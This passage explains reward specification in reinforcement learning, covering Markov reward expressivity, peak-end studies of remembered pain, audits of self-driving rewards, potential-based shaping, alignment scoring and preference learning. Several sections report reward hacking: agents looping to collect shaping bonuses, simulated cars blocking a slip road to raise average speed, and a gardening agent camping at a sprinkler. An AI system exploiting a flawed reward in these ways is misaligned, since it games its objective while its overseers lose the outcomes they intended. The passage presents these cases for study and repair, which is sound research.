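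Taking the minimum of the averages makes more sense when the rewards belong to different people. If two housemates both want the last cup, tossing a coin may seem fairer than giving it to one of them. Under any single reward, the coin toss scores halfway between the two certain outcomes, so it can't score above both. Preferring the toss breaks independence, but many people would call it fair rather than irrational. The reply about rationality is much less convincing here than for the variance penalty.

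Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly. If a designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, some Markov reward can make it so, provided the policy always takes the same action in a given state. No Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because every action that an optimal policy sometimes takes must itself be optimal.

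### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also define modal tasks, in which the reward depends on what is possible in the environment. For example, an agent might earn 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which it can't return to the start. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal reward. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment doesn't affect the ranking.

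This failure occurs because the right reward depends on the building, not because of risk or a poor memory. In a known building, the designer can list the rooms with doors that lock behind the robot and penalise entering them, but a different building needs a different list. Adding "can return" to the state would repair the reward, but someone first has to find out where it is true. Skalse and Abate sketch an agent that learns this itself by estimating how well it could return from each state, alongside its estimates for the main task, but they haven't built it.

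Modal goals, such as avoiding states from which an agent could quickly become unsafe, are useful when a simulation may be wrong. If the simulation underestimates the danger, an agent trained only to avoid unsafe states may go close to them, while one trained with the modal goal stays farther away.

### Other ways of stating a goal

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating objectives. They count one as able to express another if it can produce all the same rankings of policies in every finite environment. Their policies depend only on the current state. Some alternatives gain goals that Markov rewards can't express but lose others:

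| Objective | Can express, unlike Markov rewards | Can't express, unlike Markov rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in linear temporal logic | open the door eventually, however late | a strict ranking of three certain runs |
| Long-run average reward | spend the most time at the charger in the long run, however late the agent arrives | a preference about the first few steps only |
| Reward machine | make a sandwich in either order | nothing |
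| Reward with a bonus for random choices | play rock, paper and scissors equally | nothing |
| Any score for a whole trajectory | make a sandwich in either order | nothing |
| Function of the expected return | succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more | nothing |

An agent that opens the door with a tiny probability at each step will almost certainly open it eventually, while an agent with a probability of zero never will. A formula that requires the door to open eventually gives the first policy a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. A discounted return can't reproduce this jump because it changes only gradually as the probability approaches zero.

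An expected score cannot represent the goal of succeeding at least half the time, even if the score depends on the whole trajectory. If success scores more than failure, raising the probability of success from 50% to 60% raises the expected score, but both probabilities meet the goal equally well. The designer has to apply a function after averaging over runs. The goal also violates independence: certain success and an even chance of success are equally good, but mixing each equally with certain failure gives success probabilities of 50% and 25%, and only the first meets the goal.

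Subramani and colleagues prove that applying the function to each trajectory's return before averaging can express everything that an arbitrary score for whole trajectories can. Their proof uses rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so the function can assign each trajectory any score. They acknowledge that this result may have little practical significance, because the function need not be smooth or even increasing.

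They also suspect that the most expressive of the 17 are too hard to optimise in general. For example, specifying an objective that can represent every ranking of policies may amount to writing the ranking down.

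## When the sum and the overall judgement disagree, which is mistaken?

If we say that a return misranks two runs, we assume that the owner's overall judgement of them is right. But people usually judge a run from memory, and psychologists have found cases in which memory leads people to choose more pain over less.

### The cold-water experiment

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds at 14°C and continued for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C, which most of the students still found unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. The long trial contained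 all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more, yet 22 of the 32 chose it. In a second experiment, 24 of 37 people did the same.

The students in the first experiment turned a dial during the trials to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. The reported discomfort of 21 students fell by at least two points as the water warmed, and 17 of those students chose the long trial. Only 5 of the other 11 did, so the milder ending seems to explain the choice.

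Seventeen of the 32 students correctly said the long trial had lasted longer, and only six thought it was shorter, so the students hadn't simply lost track of time. But on average they said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which can't be right if the first 60 seconds were the same in both. After comparing the durations, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

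### Peaks, ends and duration

Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an episode roughly by averaging its most intense moment and its last one (the peak-end rule). How long the episode lasted has little effect (duration neglect).

In an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, people saw lists of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as exposure to a loud drill. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort:

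| Way of scoring discomfort | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | Less unpleasant series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | the shorter |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 | the longer |
| Average of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 | the longer |

The plain average also favours the longer series, so this example alone can't show that people pay special attention to peaks and ends. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. The peak-end score correlated with people's overall evaluations at 0.58, but the average of all moments predicted them about as well. Duration had essentially no effect. Duration neglect is therefore the better-supported finding, and it is enough to make people's judgements differ from a sum, which keeps growing as the pain goes on.

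The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied patients having colonoscopies in a Toronto hospital. The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, so the totals could differ a great deal. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports that the patients' ratings correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with duration. The doctors' ratings of the patients' pain followed the same pattern, so the cause can't be peculiar to remembering one's own pain.

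*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier et al., 2003) tested whether a milder ending would make patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant, in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time after the examination, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. Patients then ranked the colonoscopy among seven other unpleasant experiences, with 8 as the worst rank. The average rank was 4.1 for patients who had the longer procedure and 4.6 for the others. Over the following years, patients who had the longer procedure were also slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy.

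That last result makes it harder to call the patients' judgement simply a mistake. If a repeat examination prevents a serious illness, the extra discomfort may reduce the patient's lifetime suffering even though it increases the total for that day. Anyone who uses the sum as the standard has to decide what period it covers.

### Good things in the right order

People's judgements also depend on order when nothing painful is involved and the events haven't happened yet. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Of the 86% who preferred the French dinner, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. But when asked to choose the order of the two dinners, 57% put the French dinner second. These students resemble the listener who saves the best track for last, whose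 preferences no fixed discount factor can reproduce.

A reward that depends on the date could fit that particular pattern if the designer treated the two questions separately. It can't fit the answers to another of Loewenstein and Prelec's questions. They asked 51 visitors to a Chicago museum to plan five Saturday dinners. The visitors chose between plans A and B, and then between plans C and D. All four plans had dinner at home on the second and fourth weekends:

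| Plan | First weekend | Third weekend | Fifth weekend | Share choosing it | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | home | home | 12% | 0.20 |
| B | home | French | home | 88% | 0.64 |
| C | French | home | lobster | 51% | 2.36 |
| D | home | French | lobster | 49% | 2.20 |

At least 20 of the 51 visitors must have chosen both B and C. Together, B and C contain exactly the same dinners on the same weekends as A and D. These real people's choices show the same conflict as the example of the two shelves, and no per-step reward can fit them even if the state includes the date.

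Loewenstein and Prelec explain the answers by two wishes, one for things to get better and one for treats to be spread out. Their model compares what a person has received by each date with what an even spread of the same total would have provided by then. The difference, d, is positive while the better part is still to come. The value of a plan is

total + β × (sum of the d's) + σ × (sum of the sizes of the d's)

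where a positive β favours improvement and a negative σ penalises uneven plans. The last column of the table uses β = 0.1 and σ = −0.3, with a value of 0 for a dinner at home, 1 for the French dinner and 2 for the lobster. With these numbers, B beats A and C beats D, as in the majority's answers.

These preferences depend partly on how people are asked. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, argue that the usual method, asking people to choose between a rising and a falling sequence, draws attention to the trend. In one of their studies, people considered three days of experiments: an electric shock and a blood test, a hand in ice water, and a dull counting task. Given a choice of two orders, 73% wanted the worst day first. But people who saw only one order and named the payment they would need for it asked for about the same amount whichever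 order they saw. When other participants spread 30 free massages over eight years, the most common plan was roughly even.

### Moments as the standard

For Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, the sum is right and memory is wrong. They start from instant utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels at a given moment, and ask how to derive the value of a whole episode from it. They propose three axioms:

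- Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, doesn't change an episode's value.
- Making any moment better never makes the episode worse.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better.

Together these axioms imply that the value of an episode is a sum over time, after a suitable rescaling of the momentary scores. The first two are enough to rule out preferring 2, 5, 8, 4 to 2, 5, 8. The first implies that adding five neutral minutes to 2, 5, 8 doesn't change its value, and the second implies that replacing those minutes with a discomfort of 4 can't be an improvement. The peak-end rule violates the first axiom, because a neutral ending would lower its score for discomfort from 8 to 4.

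This argument is convincing for pain. If someone had offered the students a dry towel after 60 seconds, few would probably have preferred another half-minute in the water, and Kahneman and his co-authors on the cold-water study agree.

Even so, the argument gives little support to the returns that most agents maximise. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin weigh early and late moments equally, so a discounted return is wrong by their standard too. Their momentary scores also have to include the effects of earlier events. In their example, the better choice between a strenuous walk and a book in the afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They handle this by scoring how the afternoon feels, which already reflects the morning. A Markov reward can do the same only if the state records what the person did that morning.

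The main objection is that the third axiom assumes what the two sides disagree about. It excludes any value that belongs to the episode as a whole, so someone who thinks order matters has no reason to accept it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin partly concede this. They say their analysis applies only where a separate value judgement has established pleasure and pain as the right measure, which is not the case for every human outcome. The analysis probably applies to a medical procedure, but it may not apply to a career or a marriage.

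### The shape of a life

David Velleman defends the opposite view in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He imagines two lives with equal amounts of momentary well-being, one that begins in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins with a blissful childhood and declines into misery. He thinks most people would call the first a better life. If only the sum counted, a happy childhood would add the same amount to a life's value whatever disasters followed, and he doubts that anyone reads the early chapters of a biography that way.

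Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. A politician who wins office after years of struggle has earned that success through the struggle. If the same politician instead gives up and wins the lottery, the struggle contributed nothing to the good fortune, even if life afterwards is just as pleasant from day to day. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage may lead to happiness with the same partner, or to divorce and a happy second marriage. A person might reasonably prefer the first life, although both contain ten bad years followed by equal contentment.

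If Velleman is right, no formula that uses only momentary well-being scores can give the value of a life, even if it takes their order into account. Loewenstein and Prelec's model would fail along with the plain sum, because it would give both marriages the same value. A history-dependent reward could still succeed, but only if it depended on the events themselves and not just on how good each moment was.

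Critics can reply that people don't hold the sums equal when they imagine these lives. They may assume, for example, that misery is worse in old age. Velleman answers that people asked for their reasons would more likely say that it is better for a life to improve than to decline. That is a guess, and the experiments give some reason to doubt it. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that people may mentally extend a rising sequence beyond its stated end, even when the instructions forbid it, or may count the pleasure of looking forward to something good. These habits could explain a preference for the rising life, but they can't explain the marriage example, since both marriages follow the same path from bad to good.

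A different objection does apply to the marriages. A book chapter also called *Well-Being and Time* argues that a whole life is good on balance if its goods outweigh its bads, and that narrative matters only when it affects experience. On this view, the couple who stayed together are better off only if they feel better for it, perhaps because they look back on the bad years with satisfaction, and the sum already includes that feeling. Velleman has to say that one life can be better than another for the person living it even if no moment of it is better. Many people accept this about justice in a society, where a fairer distribution can be an improvement without adding to the total, but it is less obvious that it holds within one life.

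### Telling a preference from a mistake

Both readings may be right about different cases. A natural way to tell the cases apart is to show people the sum and see whether they change their minds. For the discomfort in these experiments, they usually do. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that people almost always choose the short trial when they compare hypothetical versions of the short and long trials side by side. They go wrong when they judge the two separately. Experience alone doesn't correct the error, since in a similar study with unpleasant noises, people kept preferring the longer noise through a series of ten choices.

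Preferences about wages are harder to shift. Frederick and Loewenstein cite a finding from Loewenstein and Sicherman's *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?* (1991) that 83% of people would rather have a salary that rises from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years than one that falls from $27,000 to $23,000. Yet someone with the falling salary could save part of the early pay, spend as much each year as someone with the rising one, and keep the interest, which would come to about $1,080 at 5% a year. *Negative Time Preference* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1991) reports that telling people about this advantage had little effect on their preference.

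That persistence is evidence against a memory error, because there was nothing to remember. It doesn't prove the preference is wise. People may distrust their own ability to save, which is a good reason, or they may just like the look of a rising line.

Giving up a preference doesn't prove it was mistaken either. When Frederick and Loewenstein asked 140 students which order of the French and Greek dinners they preferred and which they would pay more for, 131 gave the same answer to both questions, and about two-thirds chose to have the French dinner first. The question about payment may have exposed a shallow preference, or it may have led the students to treat a non-financial choice as a financial one. Displaying a total could have the same effect on someone judging a robot.

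So designers should also ask people why they prefer a run and check whether the reason is true of it. The students who chose the long cold-water trial named no advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and some of what they believed about it was false. The sandwich owner can justify the preference much better. The owner still wants one of each item after being told that every run brings home two, and can explain what they are for. An owner who prefers a longer and noisier cleaning run only because its last few minutes were quiet will probably drop the preference after seeing the two runs side by side. In that case the designer should correct the owner's ranking and leave the reward unchanged.

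## How often do hand-written rewards misrank trajectories, and how is it caught?

Almost anyone would rather have a car stay parked than drive halfway to its destination and crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this comparison to check rewards that researchers had written for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten closely, usually by writing to the researchers who had designed the rewards. Collisions were impossible in one of the ten tasks. Of the other nine rewards, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

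The audit covers papers from one field, published between 2017 and 2020, so its figure of seven in nine isn't an estimate for rewards in general.

### A crash that outscores a parked car

One of the seven rewards came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car earns 1 for every metre of progress and 0.05 for every km/h of speed it gains. It loses 2 if it ends up entirely in the wrong lane, and 0.00002 for a collision that does the greatest possible damage. On a route of one kilometre, a car that reaches 60 km/h and then crashes halfway into the other lane scores

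500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

A parked car scores 0. Knox and colleagues had to assume the route length and speed, but their choices hardly matter here because a car that crashed after ten metres and earned nothing for speed would still score about 8.

They made the same calculation for the other rewards, including these:

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
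| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

On the roundabout, a car receives a reward of 5 for every tenth of a second at the ideal speed and a penalty of 10 for a collision. A fifth of a second at the ideal speed therefore offsets the penalty for a collision.

The calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would generally have favored the trajectory that crashes, just as it favored the run with a late breakage in the cup example.

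These are specification failures, since a per-step reward with a large enough penalty for collisions ranks the pair correctly. In the CARLA example, a penalty of 502 would rank the parked car higher. But a car that crashes halfway through a ten-kilometre trip has earned 5,000 for progress, so the penalty would again be too small. The designer can avoid this by rewarding the share of the route the car completes, which is one half at the midpoint of a trip of any length.

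Knox and colleagues found a different fault in that reward. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both complete half the route on average, so they have the same expected return. The researchers would much rather use the service that cancels, so this too is a specification failure. Adding a reward of 1 for arriving raises the cancelling service's average to 1 and leaves the other's at 0.5.

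### How much crash risk a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. To test them further, Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash must be before the reward favours staying parked. If p is the chance of completing the trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = pG(completed) + (1 − p)G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(completed) − G(crash)]

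The intersection reward in the table subtracts 0.01 every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A crossing takes about four seconds, and a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds. Using the returns in the table, driving and staying still have equal expected return when the car crosses safely with probability p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835, so driving scores higher on average even if the car crashes on 16% of its attempts.

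At that point the car completes about 5.06 crossings per crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car crashes about once every 110 metres. Under the stricter of the two rewards, about one crash per kilometre is acceptable.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives between collisions, by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. That distance was about 2,000 times what the stricter reward demands, so none of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. The comparison is rough, because police reports miss many minor collisions and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, but neither point could explain a gap this large.

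The formula also shows how big the penalty would have to be. Rearranged, it becomes

G(parked) − G(crash) = [p/(1 − p)] × [G(completed) − G(parked)]

A completed crossing scores 1.8 more than staying parked. If the car should complete 100,000 crossings for each crash, which is about the drunk teenager's 2,000 kilometres, then a crash must score 100,000 times 1.8 less than staying parked. The crash penalty therefore has to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

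A designer might reply that such a penalty would stop the agent from learning, whereas a lenient one keeps it driving. A beginning agent crashes constantly. If crashes are penalized heavily, it correctly learns that it does better by not moving, and then it never gets the practice it needs.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. But the leniency needed depends on how well the agent currently drives, so the penalty would have to change during training even though the task stays the same. They suggest raising the penalty gradually to its true value, or starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. The reply is therefore a good reason to begin training with a penalty of 10, but not to keep it there.

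One suggestion for finding the true value is to express every outcome in money, so the designer wouldn't have to invent weights. Some of the figures already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Designers often use reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that usually goes with success, so that the agent gets useful feedback before it first succeeds. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it. Some rewards favoured staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and others penalised changing lanes.

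Each of these habits is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the designers noticed that their car always tried to stay in the centre of the track, where the reward was highest, and so missed the fastest line.

A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly does more damage. Suppose a delivery robot starts ten metres from a door. It earns 1 for each metre it moves towards the door and 20 for arriving, so the direct trip has an undiscounted return of 30. If moving away has no penalty, the robot can go back and forth over the same three metres and earn 3 per lap. After eleven laps it has 33, and it can continue until the task ends. Knox and colleagues cite several published cases of agents that looped like this, including a 1998 attempt to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle.

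No such blatant loops turned up in the driving papers, perhaps because designers had already removed them. Eight research groups described how they had written their rewards, and all of them had trained an agent, watched it, adjusted the numbers and tried again. This process catches obvious failures, such as a car going round in circles, but a slight bias towards the centre of the lane is easy to miss. Repeated tuning can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training.

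A designer can catch the subtler faults by taking a run with a suspicious behavior, making the smallest change that removes the behavior, and calculating the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the behavior.

### Which bonuses leave the ranking alone

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that potential-based shaping, the method in the marathon example, doesn't change which policies are optimal. For the delivery robot, the potential Φ could be higher for states closer to the door. The bonus for a step from state s to state s′ is

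γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, with later bonuses discounted as usual, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ cancel, as in the telescoping sum for history-dependent rewards. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Without discounting, the robot that goes three metres forward and three metres back now gains 3 and then loses 3.

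The first γ in the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is easy to forget. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and back. With the correct formula, it gains 0.9 on the first step and loses 1 on the second, which counts as 0.9 after discounting, so the total is zero. Without the γ, it gains 1 and loses a discounted 0.9, so the bonus again rewards circling with a small net gain on each lap.

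Since the two end terms remain, the bonuses preserve the ranking of two runs only if those terms don't affect the comparison:

- The runs must start in the same state. Suppose one run has a return of 10 and starts at a potential of 5, while another has a return of 8 and starts at a potential of 0. If the runs never end, the bonuses change their returns to 5 and 8, which reverses the order.
- The final term must vanish or be equal. In an endless run with γ below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to nothing as long as the potential has a limit. If runs can finish, the designer can set the potential of every final state to 0.

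Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for endless runs, two probability distributions over trajectories keep their order under every potential if they have the same probabilities of starting in each state. Otherwise, some potential reverses their order. With a time limit, the result is only approximate. For example, if γ = 0.99 and runs stop after 200 steps, the last state's potential still counts for 13% of its value.

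None of the eight closely examined driving papers that used shaping separated the shaping bonuses from the true reward or argued that the bonuses were harmless. Even a correct potential wouldn't have fixed the rewards that favour the crash, because under the conditions above it preserves the original reward's ranking, including its mistakes.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

A single misranked pair proves that a reward is faulty but says little about how faulty it is. Muslimani and colleagues measure the degree of agreement with a *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person ranks some trajectories, or lotteries over them, and the designer ranks the same ones by expected return. The coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair, using a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

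(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

Here P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The person doesn't have to compare every pair.

Their worked example is the car described earlier, with returns of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The person ranks four options from best to worst: the safe drive, staying parked, a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash, and a certain crash. The reward puts the gamble above staying parked. The other five pairs are in the right order, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A larger penalty improves it:

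| Return for a crash | Expected return of the gamble | Pairs | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 right, 1 wrong | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 right, 1 tied | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 right | 1 |

The score counts all errors equally, however serious they are. Suppose four runs with certain outcomes are, from best to worst, a quick safe drive, a slow safe drive, staying parked and a crash. A reward that swaps only the two safe drives scores 0.67, and so does one that swaps only the parked car and the crash, though the second mistake is far worse. A designer should therefore check which pairs are wrong as well as the score.

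Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. They recruited 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose rewards for an agent on a 16-square grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. The participants saw videos of 12 runs and an expert's ranking of them, then chose between two rewards at a time. The right choice was the reward that trained better agents across three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

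| Help with the choice | Right choices | Perceived workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Coefficient for each reward | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

Without help, six of the 11 participants did no better than guessing. They could have worked out the returns from the runs in front of them, but one participant complained that doing this on paper was hard and slow. Choosing the wrong reward could produce a much worse agent. In one pair, agents trained on the better reward avoided hunger for about 50 steps on average, while agents trained on the other avoided it for fewer than two.

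The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time weren't. The times also leave out the work of ranking the runs, which nobody had to do in the study because the "expert" was a formula that counted the steps without hunger. The results are good evidence that the coefficient helps once a reliable ranking exists, but producing that ranking may be harder.

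### Correcting a faulty reward

The coefficient can identify a poor reward but doesn't improve it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (October 2025) describes a method that keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction to add to each step. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. A judge then compares the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller, and the method uses these comparisons to update the correction.

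A wrong ranking can be corrected by lowering the rewards in the worse run or raising those in the better one. The method favours lowering them, and it discourages changing rewards in pairs of runs that the original reward ranks correctly. This suits rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, as in most known cases where an agent exploits a flaw in its reward.

The researchers tried it on four simulated tasks with faulty rewards:

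- A lockdown reward ignored the political cost of restrictions, so the agent kept strict rules in place when few people were infected.
- An insulin reward put the cost of treatment first, and the agent sacrificed the patient's health.
- A traffic reward paid for average speed. The self-driving cars blocked a slip road so that nobody could join the motorway and slow it down.
- A gardening reward paid for tomatoes that looked watered. They all looked watered from the sprinkler, so the agent went there and stayed.

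After two rounds, agents trained on the corrected rewards outperformed those from every competing method on three of the four tasks. On the traffic task, they tied with agents whose reward came entirely from comparisons. By the end, they outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks.

Each round used 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for the insulin task and 6,241 for the lockdown task, so two rounds of the lockdown task required 12,482. The researchers used a formula to supply the answers because, they say, asking experts for that many would cost too much. The corrected insulin reward still had faults. When agents trained on it for longer than they had during the repair, their results eventually got worse.

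Looping reappeared in one of the competing methods. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato garden, a reward function learned from scratch gave the agent reward whenever it stood on a tomato square, because runs with more of these squares had always won their comparisons. The agent therefore stayed on one tomato square, although the true reward counted only the first visit to each.

### Asking for the weights directly

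Two methods from 2026 are meant to get the reward right before training starts. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, from August, starts with choosing what to reward. The designer lists the aims of a task and keeps asking why each one matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both save time, for example, so the designer can replace them with one measure, trip time in seconds. An algorithm then uses a map of causes and effects to find the cheapest set of measures that covers everything on the list, so the reward doesn't count the same outcome twice.

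Comparisons then supply the weights. Suppose the only measures are cups and breakages, and a breakage is as bad as losing some number of cups between 0 and 100. The method asks whether the owner would accept a breakage for 50 extra cups. If the answer is yes, the number is below 50, and the next question is about 25. Seven answers narrow it down to a range of less than one cup. With n measures, the number of questions grows in proportion to

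n log(nR/ε)

where R is the size of the region that the weights could lie in at the start and ε is the acceptable error. The framework's questions are about invented runs, so it can always ask the most informative one. This is a mathematical guarantee that assumes correct answers, and nobody has yet reported an experiment with the full framework.

Some of the suggested measures, such as the highest acceleration during a trip, aren't sums over steps. A per-step reward can reproduce the highest acceleration only if the state records the maximum so far, so that the car loses reward whenever its acceleration exceeds that maximum.

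*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) also uses invented runs. Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, discuss the task until they have a short list of measures, each with a plausible range. The program then makes up "imagined trajectories", which consist only of a total for each measure. A judge might choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under lighter rules. The two options differ in at most two measures, to make the choice easier.

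Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the resulting rewards with the alignment coefficient on 500 real trajectories for each task. After 2,000 simulated comparisons with some random errors, the coefficient was 0.73 and 0.94 for two goals in the lockdown task, and 0.74 and 0.71 for two goals in the insulin task. These scores may be too high, because the simulated judge was fitted to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories.

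A second test had no such advantage. A language model judged the imagined trajectories from a written brief of the kind a careful stakeholder might produce. The alternative was to have a language model write the reward straight from the brief. For the insulin task, the coefficients were:

| Goal | Reward written from the brief | Weights from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the patient's health | 0.27 | 0.85 |
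| Keep down costs and the risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |

For one of the traffic goals, the reward written straight from the brief did better than the comparisons. Still, the first row suggests that it can be much easier to compare two concrete outcomes against a clear description of a goal than to turn that description into a formula.

No people took part in these tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether stakeholders can sensibly judge an imagined trajectory that may be physically impossible. Totals also leave out the order of events, so a listener who prefers to hear the best track last couldn't express that preference in such a comparison.

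### Errors that comparisons miss

All these checks depend on the choice of runs. Muslimani and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 54 rewards in their food-and-water task, first from 1,200 runs and then from smaller samples. The results from 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from the full set. The average rose to 0.93 with 25 runs and 0.98 with 100. This is encouraging, but the grid has only 16 squares, and the researchers made sure each sample included poor, middling and good runs.

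In a larger task, a random sample can miss a rare fault. If one run in a thousand reveals it, a sample of 12 has about a 1% chance of including such a run. The agent is much more likely to find the fault, since training searches for runs with high returns. This is a good reason to compare runs from agents trained on the reward, as the repair method does.

But the repair method can stop too early. Suppose the reference policy brings three cups and the agent has learned to bring five. A third option would bring eight, but the faulty reward rates it below bringing five. Every comparison between the agent and the reference policy agrees with the reward, so the method makes no correction and the agent never tries the third option.

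The questions in the August framework have the opposite weakness. The framework chooses each question so that either answer leaves some weights possible, which means the answers can never conflict. Its designers count this as an advantage, but without conflicts a reward designer would not discover that no weights fit. The owner with seventeen guests coming to tea would get a definite penalty for breakages, although no fixed penalty represents what that owner wants. One wrong answer would also go unnoticed and permanently rule out the correct weights. Asking a few extra questions and comparing the answers with the finished reward could reveal both problems.

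Comparing a reward with a judge's preferences also can't show whether the judge was right. A reward that matched the choices of most students in the cold-water experiment would score well on the alignment coefficient, even though it favoured extra pain. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their measure can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

Most of the errors in this section are specification failures. A better per-step reward was available for the driving tasks, and a formula had already defined one in the simulated repairs. When a person ranks the trajectories, a low coefficient could also mean that no permitted reward fits the ranking. Abel and colleagues' linear program can be used to check this from the same list of comparisons.

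## Can a reward learned from comparisons misrank the trajectories it was trained on?

A designer can fit a reward to people's choices instead of writing it by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this works with large neural networks. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network learns per-step rewards that explain the choices so far, and the agent trains to maximise their sum. The process then repeats with clips of the agent's newer behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

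The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the rewards to the choices. Write S(A) for the sum of the learned rewards in clip A. The predicted probability that the person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = e^S(A) / [e^S(A) + e^S(B)] = 1 / [1 + e^−(S(A) − S(B))]

The difference S(A) − S(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise a loss, which adds up

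−log P(chosen clip over rejected clip)

over all the comparisons. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a 50% prediction costs log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a confident wrong one costs much more.

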